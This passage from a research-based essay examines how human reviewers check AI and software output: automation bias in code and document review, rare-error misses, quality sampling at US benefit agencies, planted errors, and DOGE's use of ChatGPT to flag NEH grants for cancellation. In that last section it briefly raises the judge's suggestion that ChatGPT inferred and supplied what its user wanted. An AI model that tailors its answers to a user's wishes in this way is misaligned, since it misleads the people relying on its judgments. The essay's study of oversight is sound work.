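In the experiments with figures and scores, readers were shown the suspect item, but a reviewer given a list of flags also has to notice what the list leaves out. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) provided some of the best early evidence on whether reviewers do this. In the study, 29 developers completed 72 reviews of short programs in which the researchers had planted 48 defects. The developers worked alone in a third of the reviews and started from a review by ChatGPT in another third. In the rest, they started from a supposedly automatic review that listed every planted defect.

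ChatGPT's reviews identified 42% of the planted defects on average. Developers who started from them found a median of 50%, the same as developers working alone. They kept 89% of the model's comments and focused mostly on the lines it had marked. Developers working alone commented on 484 different lines in total, compared with 371 for those who started from ChatGPT's reviews.

By a rough calculation, these developers found few of the defects that ChatGPT missed. Of every 100 defects, ChatGPT flagged 42. If the developers kept all 42 flags and finished with 50, they found only eight of the other 58, or about one in seven. If they discarded a tenth of the correct flags, they found about one in five. Developers working alone found half of all defects. This calculation mixes an average with a median, and the defects that ChatGPT missed may have been harder for people too, but the drop is probably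 too large for difficulty alone to explain.

The developers who started from ChatGPT's reviews reported more problems overall, but the extra problems were minor. These developers were no more confident and saved no time. Even developers given a complete list of defects saved no time, because they had to check every comment against the code. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the automated review only after they have submitted their own.

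Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, found a similar narrowing among four policy experts identifying topics in interviews about AI policy in India. Two experts worked without the model and produced a joint list of 27 topics. The other two saw a model's list of 22 topics and produced a joint list of 12, mostly by merging or deleting the model's suggestions. All four then agreed on a final list of 20. Five of those topics, including policing and surveillance, were missing from the model's list and came from the experts who had worked without it.

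The experts then assigned the agreed topics to paragraphs in other interviews. With the model's suggestions, they worked more than twice as fast, at 225 words a minute instead of 96. Their agreement with the model rose from 43.9% to 71.5% on a scale that corrects for chance, and two of the four documents accounted for most of the increase. Some of the extra agreement may have been correct, but there was no independent answer key to check it against. The study included only four experts, so its results are suggestive at best.

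Both studies used versions of GPT-4, and newer systems have had mixed results. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI checker on published AI research. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) tested code-reviewing systems on known defects. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The table shows how often the systems' comments were good and how many of the known problems they found.

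| System | Comments judged valid or useful | Known problems found |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Tufano and colleagues | 89% | 42% |
| Paper checker, *To Err Is Human* | 83% | 60% |
| Gemini Code Assist, *CR-Bench-v2* | 78% | 8% |
| Best systems, *CR-Bench-v2* | – | about a third |
| Best system, Litvak | not measured | 71% |

The tests differ too much to rank the systems. Gemini Code Assist missed more than 90% of the known defects, but a developer using it would find nearly 80% of its comments useful and could easily conclude that it was thorough.

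Missing information is especially hard for models to detect. Every system in Litvak's test missed the same seven errors, all of them places where Litvak had deleted something from a paper. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compared human and AI reviews of files that give instructions to AI agents. Nearly a quarter of the human reviewers' comments were about completeness, compared with about 5% of the AI reviewers'. In 78% of the cases where people and AI had reviewed the same AI-written file, people raised a concern that the AI had missed.

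*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The doctors caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and a similar share of the objective errors. This result weakens the case for relying on people to catch omissions.

Reviewers may not realise how much they have missed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent and were confident in work that contained hidden defects. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular fault. A permit reviewer could make the same mistake by confirming that a drainage report has all its sections without checking whether the pipe is large enough.

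### Why rare errors are harder to catch

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have found it repeatedly in visual search. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reproduced it among people labelling data. In one of its studies, participants missed more than half the targets when only 10% of the items contained one.

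Someone who seldom finds anything may miss a target because they stop looking sooner. *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* notes that people searching for rare targets also often look directly at one and still miss it. A log showing that a reviewer opened every page is therefore weak evidence that they would have noticed a defect.

Adding reviewers can increase the share of defects missed if the majority decides. If each reviewer independently misses 60% of defects, a majority of three will miss about 65%, and a majority of five about 68%. The labelling study found this pattern at 10% prevalence, where misses rose as the researchers combined more judgments. But if any one of three reviewers can stop an application, only 22% of defects get through. Offices with several reviewers should therefore let a single objection trigger a closer look.

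The prevalence effect also explains why better software can make its remaining errors harder to catch. Suppose software makes 100 errors in 10,000 files and reviewers catch 90 of them, so ten get through. A new version makes only 20 errors. If errors are now so rare that reviewers catch only 40% of them, 12 will get through, two more than before. With less careful reviewers, who caught only half of the original 100 errors, 50 would have got through, so the new version would be an improvement even if nobody checked its work.

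The remaining errors are also likely to be harder to catch. If a new model stops inventing figures but still misapplies the rules, the errors left are the kind that participants in the emissions study caught 31% of the time. Naito argues that highly accurate output can therefore take more effort to verify than less accurate output.

Suggestions are wrong far more often in most laboratory experiments than they would be in an office. More than half the scored figures in the emissions study were wrong. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, people searched for a letter T among letter Ls, with boxes that a model had supposedly drawn around the targets. Even the most accurate version was wrong 5% of the time. These experiments may therefore underestimate the share of errors that reviewers would miss when the software is nearly always right.

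In the same search experiments, people had more trouble noticing targets the model had missed than rejecting its false alarms, according to *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies with 19,774 participants. Taib and colleagues found the same pattern among experienced mammogram readers.

### Explanations, order and accountability

Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations meant to help reviewers spot faulty steps in the software's reasoning often don't help and can make people trust wrong advice more. In an experiment with 92 radiologists, coloured maps of suspicious areas improved accuracy only when the AI was right, and encouraged over-diagnosis when it was wrong. In other studies, complicated explanations added to people's mental load, while very simple ones were especially misleading when the AI was wrong.

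*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several kinds of help for people checking facts. People who saw the model's verdict together with its evidence and reasoning did worse than unaided people on items the model got wrong. Some other kinds of help did not have this effect. This is a reason to try showing reviewers the relevant passage and rule without a verdict, so that they have to reach their own.

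Sending difficult cases to people may not help if they also see the model's answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, and the model was wrong on 76 of them. People who saw the model's suggestions followed 77% of the correct ones and 61% of the wrong ones. The suggestions did not meaningfully improve people's answers to the questions the model got wrong.

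Explanations work better when they make checking easier. Romeo and Conti cite an experiment in which 731 people solved mazes with AI help. The results suggested that explanations can reduce over-reliance when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to use. A flag that gives the sheet number, the measured stair width and the required width is easier to check than a paragraph on why the design probably complies, which gives the reviewer more to read and nothing definite to measure.

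*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes an interface that showed users a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. Users found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. An office that judged the interface by speed and user satisfaction would therefore have overestimated its benefit.

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer has a better record. In an experiment with 199 people, Buçinca and colleagues tested this along with other ways of making people think first, such as making them wait for the answer. Taken together, these methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did, though participants preferred the explanations. But in a study of radiologists and cardiologists, those who judged first sometimes clung to their own answer, and sometimes became too trusting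 once the AI agreed with them.

The evidence is mixed on whether accountability makes people check AI suggestions more carefully. Romeo and Conti cite an experiment on choosing job candidates in which warning people about possible AI errors made them check more, but stressing their responsibility did not. In six experiments with more than 1,300 people, including 160 service workers, Kunz and Le found that complacency came mainly from a lack of accountability for checking, and that heavy workloads strengthened the effect. Both results could be right if people check much more when they expect someone to examine their work, but little more when they are only told they are responsible.

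### Which findings hold for experts

Some of the strongest evidence that experts follow wrong advice comes from medicine. In a study of 30 doctors reading heart traces, cited by Romeo and Conti, an incorrect automated diagnosis cut accuracy from about 85% to 42% among doctors training in cardiology, and from 86% to 27% among the others. Experience helped, but the cardiology trainees still lost about half their accuracy, and the fall was similar among very experienced radiologists in the mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues.

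Researchers at the University of the Basque Country tested whether a finding from lay people would hold for doctors. Practising physicians treated fictitious patients whom an AI system had wrongly classified as highly or weakly sensitive to a medicine. The physicians kept relying on the classification despite seeing results that contradicted it. In a second experiment the medicine had no effect, and the physicians also failed to notice this. The results closely matched those of an earlier study with lay participants, according to the news site DHInsights.

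Experts don't always defer, however. Three studies in the review, one of them with 124 police officers, found no general automation bias. People mostly accepted advice that matched what they already believed. In one of the three, participants deciding whether to end teachers' contracts were more likely to follow a low score if the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name. Reviewers in an approvals office who behaved this way would fail to correct the software's errors mainly when those errors matched their own prejudices.

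Some of these findings are better supported than others. Researchers have replicated the prevalence effect many times, and have found that both lay people and experts rely too much on wrong suggestions. Several experiments also show that a model's misses are harder to notice than its false alarms. The result on typing corrections is supported by earlier work in which survey researchers found that people are less likely to give an answer if it leads to extra work. Evidence on first impressions conflicts, since another study in the review found that people relied on a system more when they saw its strengths first.

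The difference between harsh and lenient AI scores was found in one large experiment, which needs repeating. Evidence that reviewers focus on flagged lines is also limited. Tufano and colleagues tested working professionals and compared them with unaided reviewers, but had only 24 reviews in each group. Choi and colleagues had only four experts. Eye-tracking results from mammography also suggest this focus, but a large experiment with permit reviewers and current models would be much more convincing.

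### When reviewers share a model's blind spots

A second reviewer adds less when both rely on the same software, and two AI reviewers also tend to raise the same points. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* reports an overlap of 21% between two AI reviewers and 3% between two people. These percentages appear to be shares of all possible pairings of one reviewer's criticisms with the other's, so they would understate how many points the reviewers have in common. Human reviews averaged about nine criticisms, which makes about 80 pairings, and 3% of those is two or three matches. AI reviews averaged about four, which makes 16 pairings, and 21% of those is more than three matches. If this reading is right, two people share about a quarter of their points, while two AI reviewers share most of theirs.

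The researchers also found that an AI reviewer raised 27.1% of a human reviewer's points, about the same share as a second human did (25.8%). A second AI reviewer adds much less variety. This may be partly because the study limited each AI reviewer to five criticisms, which could have pushed them towards the same obvious ones.

Litvak's test is more encouraging about combining models. The best system found 71 of the planted errors, and all the systems together found 93. Different models can therefore catch many of the errors that others miss when the error is something wrong on the page. They also share some gaps, since all of them missed the same seven deletions.

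People can also misjudge how much their own evidence overlaps with the software's. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, although extra contextual information about the cases did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, but also treated them as independent of their own information. If a radiologist's judgment and the software's prediction both draw on the same shadow on an X-ray, treating them as independent counts that shadow twice. A permit reviewer could make the same mistake when an AI flag and their own suspicion both come from one unclear drawing.

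*Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* (Gans, 2026) uses an economic model to examine whether a journal should give an AI report to both reviewers, one or neither. In the model, a human review is valuable for what it adds to the AI's assessment. If both reviewers see the same report, they may investigate the same points and repeat the same mistakes. If only one sees it, the journal can get both an AI-assisted review and an independent one.

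In an invented example, a set of files contains 100 defects, and the software flags 50 of them. A reviewer who doesn't see the flags finds half of all the defects, while one who does finds 90% of the flagged defects but only 20% of the others. The two reviewers' misses are otherwise independent.

| Who sees the flags | Flagged defects found | Unflagged defects found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither reviewer | 37.5 | 37.5 | 75 |
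| One reviewer | 47.5 | 30 | 77.5 |
| Both reviewers | 49.5 | 18 | 67.5 |

Showing the flags to one reviewer works best here, and showing them to both is worse than not using the software. Showing them to both works best if the flags distract reviewers less, so that reviewers who see them find more than about 43% of the unflagged defects, close to the 50% they would find unaided.

Gans notes that some reviewers may already be using AI privately, and if their tools make similar errors, their reviews are less independent than they look. An official report could then help by replacing some of that private use, although giving it to only one reviewer may still be better. Gans also notes that holding the report back until the reviews are in, as Tufano and colleagues suggest, may not fully protect independence, because reviewers who know which issues the AI will check may leave those issues to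 it.

The best policy depends on how reviewers respond to the AI report, which an office can test. Gans proposes randomly varying which reviewers receive the report and comparing how much reviewers disagree under each arrangement. A journal can do this without knowing the true quality of any paper. A permit office with two reviewers per file could run the same test, but it would have to record each reviewer's findings before they conferred.

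## Quality sampling and planted errors as checks on the reviewers

Comparing two reviewers can show that software flags narrow their attention, but not how many defects both missed. An office needs quality samples or planted errors to estimate that number. Supporters of these methods argue that when nobody can oversee every decision, an office should oversee the process that produces decisions. US benefit agencies have tried this for decades.

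The largest of them is the Social Security Administration (SSA), which receives about 2.2 million disability claims a year. If it rejects a claim, the claimant can ask for reconsideration, then a hearing before an administrative law judge, then a review by the agency's Appeals Council. After that, the claimant can go to federal court.

### How Insight checked disability decisions

An SSA judge typically decides a case, has a decision writer draft the written decision, and then reviews the draft. Staff in the Appeals Council's office developed software called Insight to find errors in these written decisions. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022), Insight extracts the findings from the decision, adds a few facts from the agency's records, such as the claimant's date of birth, and runs about 30 checks. Some use fixed rules and others use machine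 learning.

One of Insight's checks flags citations of regulations that don't exist. Another flags contradictions, such as a finding that the claimant can do a particular job when the limitations listed in the same decision rule it out. Decision writers can run Insight on a draft before the judge issues it, and Appeals Council analysts can run it on the decisions they review. Each flag links to the relevant policy, and the user decides whether there is a mistake.

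Insight does not process the medical evidence. Ho, Marcus and Ray (2021), in *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, suggest that adding the claimant's file could bring major improvements. One person's medical records can exceed 1,000 pages, according to the National Academy of Social Insurance's *Phase One Report* (2025). If a judge overlooked a scan on page 640, the decision could still be internally consistent and receive no flag. Insight may catch many of the errors visible in the decision itself, but it must catch very few of those that only someone reading the file could find.

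### Whether Insight improved the decisions

The Appeals Council's office made Insight available to all its analysts in August 2017 and studied about 50,000 cases from the first five months. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019) reports the results. Analysts who used Insight recorded 0.9 errors per case, compared with 0.7 for those who didn't. Senior staff returned 12.6% of the users' cases for more work, compared with 21.5% of the non-users' cases, and the users' cases took 4.7 fewer days.

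These differences are encouraging, but analysts chose whether to use Insight, and the more careful ones may have chosen it more often. Senior staff also used Insight about a quarter of the time, so some cases may have passed because the analyst and the senior staff member had dealt with the same flags. The study also doesn't show whether analysts who used Insight became worse at finding errors it hadn't flagged.

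A second study found that two of the flags were right more than 86% of the time. That figure does not measure how many errors the flags missed. In the inspector general's survey, 80% of the 274 users said the flags were accurate, but one user described finding a few legal errors in a decision where Insight had found none.

SSA also extended Insight to the hearing offices, hoping that better drafts would lead the Appeals Council to send back fewer cases. By September 2018 all decision writers had it, and they had to use it for decisions fully in the claimant's favour. An extra check was useful there because claimants don't appeal when they win. SSA had randomly reviewed only 1.6% of favourable decisions before payment in 2014 and 2015.

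The inspector general could not determine whether Insight had improved the drafts or reduced the number of cases sent back, because the hearing offices had not compared decisions written with and without it. SSA's policy office also had not checked whether the flags matched agency policy. SSA agreed to develop measures of Insight's performance and to have the policy office review the flags.

Three years later, Glaze and colleagues reported that SSA's internal studies had linked Insight to better work and faster processing, but that formal evaluation of its effect on accuracy had been limited. Ho, Marcus and Ray found no rigorous evaluation. Gerald Ray, who worked on both publications, had been deputy executive director of the office that developed Insight, so neither publication is hostile to the tool. In April 2025, the National Academy of Social Insurance reported that Insight was still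 in use at hearings and the Appeals Council. By then, SSA was also exploring generative AI to help write disability decisions, which would mean its reviewers had drafts to check as well as flags.

### The veterans' board that re-read a random sample

For nearly 15 years, the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears veterans' appeals over benefits, had a team of full-time staff attorneys re-read a random 5–10% of its judges' draft decisions. When the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote the judge a memo so the judge could correct the draft before issuing it. The Board wanted the programme to measure accuracy and to reduce the number of decisions that the courts sent back.

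Because the Board chose the cases at random, the reviewed and unreviewed ones should have differed only in whether they were reviewed. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality review of mass adjudication*, used this natural experiment to test the programme on nearly 600,000 cases from 2002 to 2016. If the attorneys were catching important errors, veterans should have appealed fewer of the reviewed decisions, and the courts should have overturned fewer of them. The researchers found no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals, and their estimates were precise enough to make a large benefit unlikely.

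They concluded that the programme failed because its two purposes conflicted. The Board reported an accuracy rate to Congress, and finding more errors would have lowered it. According to SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, an account from the Stanford institute where Ho works, the Board counted errors extremely leniently and reported accuracy of 91% to 95% for over a decade. When veterans appealed decisions that the attorneys had passed as error-free, nearly three-quarters of the cases still came back to the Board.

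Veterans are more likely to appeal the Board's weak decisions, so this doesn't mean that three-quarters of all its decisions were wrong. But it suggests why the review had so little effect. The attorneys found errors in only six of every 100 drafts, for a reported accuracy of 94%. Even if the judges had corrected all six, the reviewed decisions would have been almost the same as the others.

David Ames, one of the researchers, had run the quality review office and come to suspect that its work wasn't helping veterans. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, by Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, argues that the Board used the programme to reassure Congress with "the appearance of accuracy". Ho and Marcus add in *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer* that the programme gave the Board no incentive to improve.

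The study is strong evidence against this programme but much weaker evidence against re-reading in general. A stricter standard might have produced more corrections. The comparison also could not detect a benefit shared by reviewed and unreviewed decisions, such as every judge taking more care because any decision might be reviewed.

The later record shows little sign of such an improvement. Curda (2023) reported in *VA Disability Benefits*, testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), that the veterans' court had sent back about 80% of appealed decisions over three fiscal years. The government's own lawyers sometimes agree that the Board erred and join the veteran in asking the court to send the case back, so strict judges can't be the whole explanation.

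By then the Board was sampling about 300 cases a month, divided between its old and new appeals systems, which was enough to estimate accuracy in each to within five percentage points. But the attorneys count only errors they consider "undebatable". Most of the team, as well as its chief, must agree on an error before they tell the judge, who can still ignore it. The Board had also lost data, so GAO could not verify its accuracy rates for two of the four years it examined.

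Ho, Marcus and Ray recommend that agencies publish the precise standard they use and anonymised results for individual cases, so that outsiders can check the accuracy rate. They also want agencies to test the standard. If courts send back decisions that passed the review as often as unreviewed ones, the standard is probably too lenient.

### How many files an office needs to re-read

The invented permit office with 10,000 files shows how large a sample has to be. Its software flags 1,350 files, 400 of them defective. The other 8,650 include another 100 defective files, but the office doesn't know that number. Suppose it picks 300 of the unflagged files at random and reads each one properly, which takes three hours per file. On average, the sample will contain 300 × 100 ÷ 8,650, or about 3.5 defective files.

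If the software missed defects in 100 of 8,650 files, the chance that a random sample of 300 contains none of those files is roughly (1 − 100/8,650)³⁰⁰, or 3%. If the people re-reading the sample overlook four defects in ten, the chance that they find none rises to about 12%, so they are still quite likely to discover that the software misses something.

The sample is much less useful for estimating how many defects the unflagged files contain. If it turns up three defects, the best estimate for all the unflagged files is 87, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 18 to 250. If it turns up none, the office can be 95% confident only that the unflagged files contain fewer than about 90 defects, assuming that its re-readers catch everything.

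A larger sample gives a better estimate but takes more time. The table compares the original example with one in which the software misses twice as many defects.

| Random sample | Reading time | Defects expected if the software missed 100 | Defects expected if it missed 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 unflagged files | 900 hours | 3.5 | 7 |
| 1,200 unflagged files | 3,600 hours | 14 | 28 |
| 300 flagged files | 900 hours | 89 | 89 |

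Five defects in a sample of 300 would be consistent with either number. A sample of 1,200 would usually distinguish between them, but it would take nearly a quarter of the office's 15,000 hours, compared with 6% for the smaller sample. The office could instead re-read 300 files a year and combine the results, provided it didn't change the software in the meantime.

Sampling flagged files turns up many more defects per hour of reading, and it shows how many flags were right and whether reviewers dealt with them properly. It can't show how many defects the software missed, because none of those are in the flagged files. The expected result is the same whether the software missed 100 defects or 200. An office that samples only flagged files could report excellent results for years while its software overlooked an entire type of defect.

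Ho, Marcus and Ray suggest stratified sampling, in which an agency re-reads extra files of a kind it suspects of causing errors. A permit office might choose applications for houses on steep slopes. However, reviewers may then take more care with slopes and less with everything else. The office would still need to re-read some files chosen purely at random, since its suspicions come from problems it already knows about.

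The choice of which files to re-read can also push decisions in one direction. In the early 1980s, an SSA programme called the Bellmon Review initially targeted judges who were especially likely to grant benefits. The agency ended it after lawsuits and a political backlash. A permit office that re-read only its approvals might similarly teach reviewers that refusing is safer.

### What planted errors add

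The sample of 300 tests the software, so the re-readers have to count every defect in the files, including those the first reviewer caught. It is a poor test of the reviewers. In the example, careful reviewers miss 30 of the 100 unflagged defects, while complacent ones miss 80. A sample of 300 would contain about one missed defect in the first case and three in the second, too small a difference to judge anyone by.

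Planted errors make the difference much easier to see. If the office plants 50 defects in unflagged files, careful reviewers will find about 35 and complacent ones about 10. The office also doesn't need anyone to re-read the files, because it knows where the defects are.

Airports have used this method for many years under the name threat image projection. Software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's real bag. After the screener responds, the software shows that the item was planted and whether the screener caught it. Managers can then calculate a catch rate for each screener. Screeners also see threats more often, which should help because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

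Laboratory research gives that hope some support. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues tried several ways to stop people missing rare targets, and most failed. Giving people short periods with many targets and full feedback did work, and they went on to miss fewer targets when targets became rare again and the feedback stopped. But they improved because they became more willing to report a target, not because they got better at telling targets from harmless objects. In a permit office, reviewers trained this way would probably ask applicants more unnecessary questions.

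Evidence from airports is less encouraging. Meuter and Lacherez (2016) analysed screeners' results on planted images at an Australian airport and found that detection fell during longer spells at the screen when bags were arriving quickly. The planted images measured the decline but evidently didn't prevent it. In 2015, undercover testers got banned items past US airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, although screeners there had worked with planted images for years. This shows that a screening system can include planted errors and still perform very badly, but not that the planted images were useless, since the tests covered body scanners and searches as well as X-rays.

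An office may also fail to use the results. GAO reported in 2016 that the US airport security agency's data from planted images were incomplete, which limited what the agency could learn from them.

Planting errors in permit files would take more work than planting images of guns on a screener's screen, because those images disappear when the screener presses a button. The office would have to remove a planted error, such as a staircase drawn too narrow, before anyone approved the drawings or wrote to the architect. It would need altered copies of the files, a list of its changes and someone to intercept the reviewer's decision.

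Planting defects frequently would be harder still. In the example, about one unflagged file in 87 is defective, and the office would have to plant defects in 765 more files to raise that to one in ten. Planting defects in fifty files is enough to measure the reviewers' performance, but probably not enough to change what they expect to find.

The planted defects also have to resemble the ones that matter. A language model could write hundreds of them with little effort, but they might be the kinds that language models easily find. Real defects uncovered by quality samples would be a better source. The office should also plant omissions, such as a missing soil report, because these are especially hard for AI systems to detect.

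### Workload limits and measures of reviewers' work

If a quality sample shows that reviewers are missing too much, the reason may be that they have too many files. Ho, Marcus and Ray report that SSA capped each judge's work at 960 decisions a year in 2013 as part of an effort to improve quality. A judge who works 2,000 hours a year and makes 960 decisions has about two hours for each one, including the hearing. A judge who spent the whole two hours reading a 1,000-page medical file would have about seven seconds a page.

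A cap on the number of cases doesn't guarantee enough time for each. A thin file counts the same as a thick one, and a judge under an annual cap can still rush through a hundred cases in a busy month. Permit offices could instead set daily limits that count pages or flags as well as files.

Such limits become more important as software speeds up the rest of the process. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an Australian report on interacting AI agents, lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures it examines. With a firm limit on each reviewer's load, extra files wait in a queue. The delay hurts applicants, but managers can see from the queue that the office needs more reviewers, which hurried approvals would hide.

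The Board of Veterans' Appeals shows how an accuracy rate can hide this pressure. The Board used to decide about 50,000 cases a year, and SIEPR reported that it later decided 85,000 in one year while still claiming 94% accuracy. About 100 of its staff attorneys had already complained to Congress in 2017 about higher production quotas and poor training. The Board may have become more efficient, but its accuracy rate barely changed under those conditions, so the rate probably wasn't a good measure of accuracy.

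An office can also monitor its reviewers continuously by recording how long they spend on each file, how often they override the AI and how many planted errors they catch. Time per file is most informative when it is very short, because nobody can assess a drainage report in 40 seconds. A long time proves much less, because the reviewer may have left the file open during lunch. If the office requires at least 20 minutes per file, reviewers can leave the file open until the time has passed and then enter a decision.

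The override rate is harder to interpret. Suppose reviewers change 2% of the software's proposals. That is reasonable if the software is wrong 2% of the time and reviewers change the right ones, but alarming if it is wrong 10% of the time. The office has to re-read a random sample to tell which is true. Setting a target for overrides would make the rate even less informative, since reviewers could meet it by changing trivial wording. A falling rate could mean that the software has improved or that reviewers have stopped disagreeing with it.

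Planted-error detection comes closest to measuring what the office wants to know, but reviewers can learn to recognise the plants. If the altered parts of the drawings have a slightly different font, a reviewer can score 95% by looking for the font. Reviewers may also concentrate on the kinds of defect that the office usually plants. The office should keep changing the kinds of defect it plants, and should be suspicious if detection rises while quality samples show as many real defects getting through as before.

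All three measures become less reliable when managers use them to reward or punish people. The Board's accuracy rate affected its funding, which gave it a reason to count errors leniently. A permit office could assign the re-reading of files to people whose managers don't benefit from a good score. Ho, Marcus and Ray warn that outsiders may know less about the work and that reviewers may distrust them, so the best choice may be experienced reviewers from another office.

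### What sampling does for the person wronged

An accurate estimate of the Board's error rate does not help a veteran whose claim it has wrongly refused. If the Board re-reads one case in 20, the other 19 veterans get no second reading. In the permit example, the sample of 300 would contain only three or four of the 100 unflagged defects, so the people who will live in the other houses would be no safer.

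Defenders of sampling reply that appeals exist to correct individual decisions, while sampling improves the system for everyone. Ho, Marcus and Ray argue that the constitutional right to due process is best understood as protecting the accuracy of the whole system. Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer (2026) make a similar argument about civil courts, where many people have no lawyer. They say that due process must cover the steps courts take to ensure accuracy "at scale", as well as the procedural rights that capable litigants can use.

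The reply is persuasive about why an agency needs sampling, but it relies on appeals to protect individuals, and many people can't use them. To appeal, a person has to know that something is wrong and have the time, money and persistence to challenge it. The lack of an appeal is also no sign that a decision was right. Ho, Marcus and Ray cite the veterans' study as evidence that cases nobody appealed contained errors about as often as cases in general.

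Appeals can also come too late. According to SIEPR, a disputed veteran's claim took seven years on average to resolve, and in one quarter of 2016, 7% of the cases the benefits office counted as resolved had ended because the veteran died. More recently, NOTUS's *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes* reported that the number of pending higher-level reviews, an earlier stage of appeal, had doubled since President Trump took office. Appeals help even less with wrongful approvals, because applicants have no reason to challenge them.

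Sampling can help some of these people if the office uses each defect it finds to look for others like it. Suppose a re-reader finds an undersized beam that the software missed because it couldn't interpret a certain type of drawing. The office can correct that approval, then search for every other approval based on the same type of drawing and re-read those files in full. Applicants whose files were never sampled would benefit without having to appeal. This works only for errors with a common cause that the office can search for. If a reviewer overlooked one beam because he was tired, the office won't find the error by searching its records.

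## When the law counts human review as real

An office can use quality samples and planted errors to check whether its reviewers are really reviewing, but a court has to work that out afterwards from emails, spreadsheets and testimony. There is an unusually detailed record of this kind for the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US agency that funds work in subjects such as history and literature. In April 2025, more than 1,400 scholars and institutions received letters cancelling their NEH grants, which were worth over $100 million in total. An official had used ChatGPT to find reasons for cancelling many of them.

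The case involved grant cancellations, not approvals, so it is an imperfect guide for a permit office. Experts had already judged the grant applications, and some recipients had taken leave from their jobs to do the work. Everyone who lost a grant knew it and had a reason to sue, whereas a wrongly approved permit leaves no one in that position. The case is still useful because the record shows who read what before a person's name went on each decision.

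### Who read the humanities grants

Panels of peer reviewers normally assess an application first, according to the federal court's ruling on the cancellations, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026). NEH staff then make a recommendation, as does the National Council on the Humanities, whose members include 26 private citizens chosen for their knowledge of the humanities or commitment to them. The agency's chair makes the final decision. Chairs have followed the Council more than 90% of the time. The chair can reasonably rely on the work of the several experts who have already studied the application, so this high rate of agreement doesn't have to mean rubber-stamping.

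The agency's own staff began the 2025 review after President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI). They rated every grant since January 2021 as high, medium, low or not applicable for DEI and related subjects. On 12 March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's new cost-cutting unit, met the agency's leaders. Both men were in their twenties and had no experience of government, grant administration or judging humanities projects.

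Fox concentrated on the grants that staff had rated "not applicable". There were 1,162 of them, according to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Plaintiffs’ Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026), a court filing by the groups that sued. He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin with yes or no and to give an explanation in under 120 characters, or about 20 words. Fox did not define DEI and testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term.

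| Who | What they read for the cancellations | Relevant expertise | Influence on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEH staff | Grants awarded since 2021 | Running humanities grants | DOGE disregarded their "not applicable" ratings |
| ChatGPT | Short descriptions | – | A "yes" put a grant on the cancellation list |
| Fox and Cavanaugh | Short descriptions, amounts and unspent funds | None | Chose which grants to cancel |
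| Michael McDonald, acting chair | DOGE's spreadsheets | The agency's top lawyer | Could suggest exceptions |
| National Council | Nothing | Knowledge of the humanities | None |

Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox did not read the applications or visit the projects' websites. The first letters went out about three weeks after the March meeting, so even if both men had worked 60-hour weeks on nothing else, they would have had only about 15 minutes for each grant they cancelled.

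### What ChatGPT's labels added

Some of ChatGPT's reasons were absurd. It labelled a whaling museum's exhibition as DEI because the museum wanted an "inclusive" experience for visitors. It also gave that label to projects to preserve old Boston Pops concert recordings and publish the surviving laws of ancient Rome. The words "relate at all" may be enough to explain these answers, since almost any project about people relates to diversity somehow. McMahon suggests that the model may have inferred what Fox wanted and supplied it. That is possible, but nobody tested it, and ChatGPT did answer no for some grants.

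The government could not identify any grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's reason, so on this record his override rate was zero. He copied the model's reasons word for word into the spreadsheets he sent to McDonald, who did not know that ChatGPT had written them.

Most grants that ChatGPT did not flag were cancelled anyway. According to the American Council of Learned Societies, Fox and Cavanaugh also reviewed about 400 grants that neither the staff nor the model had flagged, and treated them as wasteful unless they matched the administration's priorities. Only about 40 grants kept their funding, many of them for archives such as George Washington's papers. Even if all 40 came from the unflagged group, nine in ten grants in that group were cancelled. Without ChatGPT, the two men would probably have cancelled nearly as many grants, but with fewer written reasons.

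### What happened to the staff's objections

On 1 April, McDonald wrote to Fox on behalf of the agency's leaders that the grants that staff had rated "not applicable" were "harmless when it comes to promoting DEI". He argued that DOGE should let a project continue if the stated reason showed no connection to DEI, but conceded in the same email that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

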